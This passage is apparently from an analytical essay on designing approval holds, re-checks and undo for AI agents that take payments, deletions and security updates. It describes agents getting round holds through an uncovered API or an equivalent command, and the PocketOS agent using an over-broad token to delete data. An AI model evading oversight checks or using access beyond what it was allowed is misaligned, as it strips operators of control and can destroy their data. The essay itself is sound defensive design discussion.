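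*Temporal Patterns* lets someone with higher authority shorten a hold, provided that at least five minutes remain, and it flags anyone who calls more than half of their requests urgent. An agent that repairs network faults could be flagged even if it labels its requests accurately, since most of its work is urgent. A better check would be to review the actions whose holds were shortened and count how many could have waited.

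People will also want to approve routine actions once instead of each time. AWS allows this but advises limiting each standing approval to a particular command or resource, making it revocable, and asking again at intervals if the risk is higher. "Pay the electricity company up to €200 a month" would be narrow enough, unlike "approve all payments". Standing approvals could become a formality, much as some used-car dealers in Victoria had buyers sign away the right to withdraw as part of the usual paperwork.

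### When does an approval go stale?

Suppose a manager approves a payment on Monday, the company blocks the supplier on Tuesday over suspected fraud, and the agent pays on Wednesday. The manager's decision was sound when she made it, but the facts changed during the delay.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) provides direct evidence that agents act on outdated facts. It describes a test with 66 tasks in which agents checked something, such as a file or a web page, and then acted after it had changed. Three fixes combined reduced the share of runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. A holding period can make the problem worse by extending the gap between check and action to days. If there is a 1% chance each day that a relevant fact changes, 2% of approvals will be out of date after two days and 26% after thirty.

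One response is to lock what the person approved. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the whole request when it asks for approval and later resumes from exactly that point. This stops the agent from changing the amount after the manager has agreed to it, but the saved request still names the blocked supplier.

Other designs check again before the agent acts. In *Faramesh* (2026), after a person approves an action, the software tests it again against the current rules and facts before releasing it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the circumstances in which the person gave it, so blocking the supplier would cancel the approval. Each approval also works only once, so if the connection fails just after the agent has paid and the agent tries again, it can't pay twice.

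A payment needs protection against both changes by the agent and changes in the world. The second check should be automatic where the facts are simple, such as a supplier's status or an account balance, and only payments whose facts have changed should go back to a person. Otherwise repeat approvals will use up the reviewer's 50 checks a day. The software could also ask the principal to renew an approval before it expires, so that the wait doesn't start again, as it does for a patient whose consent to sterilization runs out.

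### How do actions get round a hold?

Railway's 48-hour hold did not cover the API that the agent used, which is the most direct evidence that a hold on one channel is not enough. The firearm studies are analogous, since waiting periods seem to have less effect near a state without one.

The hold should therefore sit in the service that carries out the action, because every request must pass through it. Narrow permissions also help, because they leave the agent fewer routes to the action. According to Abdelwahab, the token that the PocketOS agent found gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but the page for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious.

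An agent can get round a hold without intending to. If it is trying to clear storage space and the software holds its command to delete a volume, it may try the next command that works, such as one that empties the tables inside. A hold should therefore apply to any command with the same effect. Developers could test this by holding an action on a copy of the system and watching what the agent does next.

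### Fixed holds, graded approval or undo?

Companies have to decide how much to rely on each of three approaches. One is a fixed hold, which makes every action of a certain kind wait. AWS, for example, makes customers wait at least seven days to delete a key, however sure they are. Nobody has to estimate the risk, so neither a bad estimate nor planted text can weaken the protection.

Graded approval sends only risky actions to a person. Its supporters point out that people can't examine every action carefully and that most actions don't need it. Investing in ways to undo actions removes the need to predict which ones will go wrong, and lets sound actions take effect at once. But as with a cooling-off right, someone has to notice the mistake while there is still time to reverse it.

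An agent proposes to pay an £8,000 invoice to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. Being able to reverse the payment offers little protection, because a fraudster can move the money on before anyone asks for it back. A fixed 24-hour hold would give the company time to phone the supplier, but it would also delay hundreds of ordinary payments. The delay may do no harm if the invoice isn't due for two weeks, because the hold can end before the due date.

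Graded approval fits this case best. A fixed rule can easily flag new bank details, and an employee can call the supplier on a number the company already has. Regular payments to a known account can go ahead. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports this approach only if we assume the employee catches nearly every mistake.

Graded approval is less reliable for data deletions because the dangerous ones may look routine, as the one at PocketOS did to the agent. A fixed hold and undo work well together. The service can remove the data from use at once and keep a copy for 30 days, so that anyone who needs the data will notice it is missing and can ask for it back. The agent can keep working meanwhile, and the main cost is a month's storage.

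This works less well if the agent needs the storage space, or if the data must disappear quickly, for example because it contains stolen passwords. It also doesn't settle what to do about work people have done since the deletion.

A fixed holding period could do damage when an agent needs to install an urgent security repair. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an agent finds that the company's website has a known flaw and that a repaired version of the component came out an hour ago. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each day that someone attacks through the flaw, and a 0.1% chance that the new version is malicious. Waiting three days to avoid the second risk would mean accepting a 5.9% chance of an attack. For a routine update, the same wait would do little harm.

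*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects to such waits on these grounds, and because they also delay ordinary bug fixes. GitHub meets part of the objection by applying its three-day wait only to non-security updates. An exemption for security updates should depend on an independent warning about the flaw, because if the new version's description were enough, an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix.

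Graded approval would mean waking an employee, and if nobody answers and silence counts as refusal, the website stays open to attack until morning. Undo helps if the new version breaks something, because the agent can reinstall the old one, but it can't take back passwords that a malicious version has already copied. It may be safer for the agent to switch off the affected part of the website, which anyone can switch back on, than to install the new version or wait. An employee could then approve the repair in the morning.
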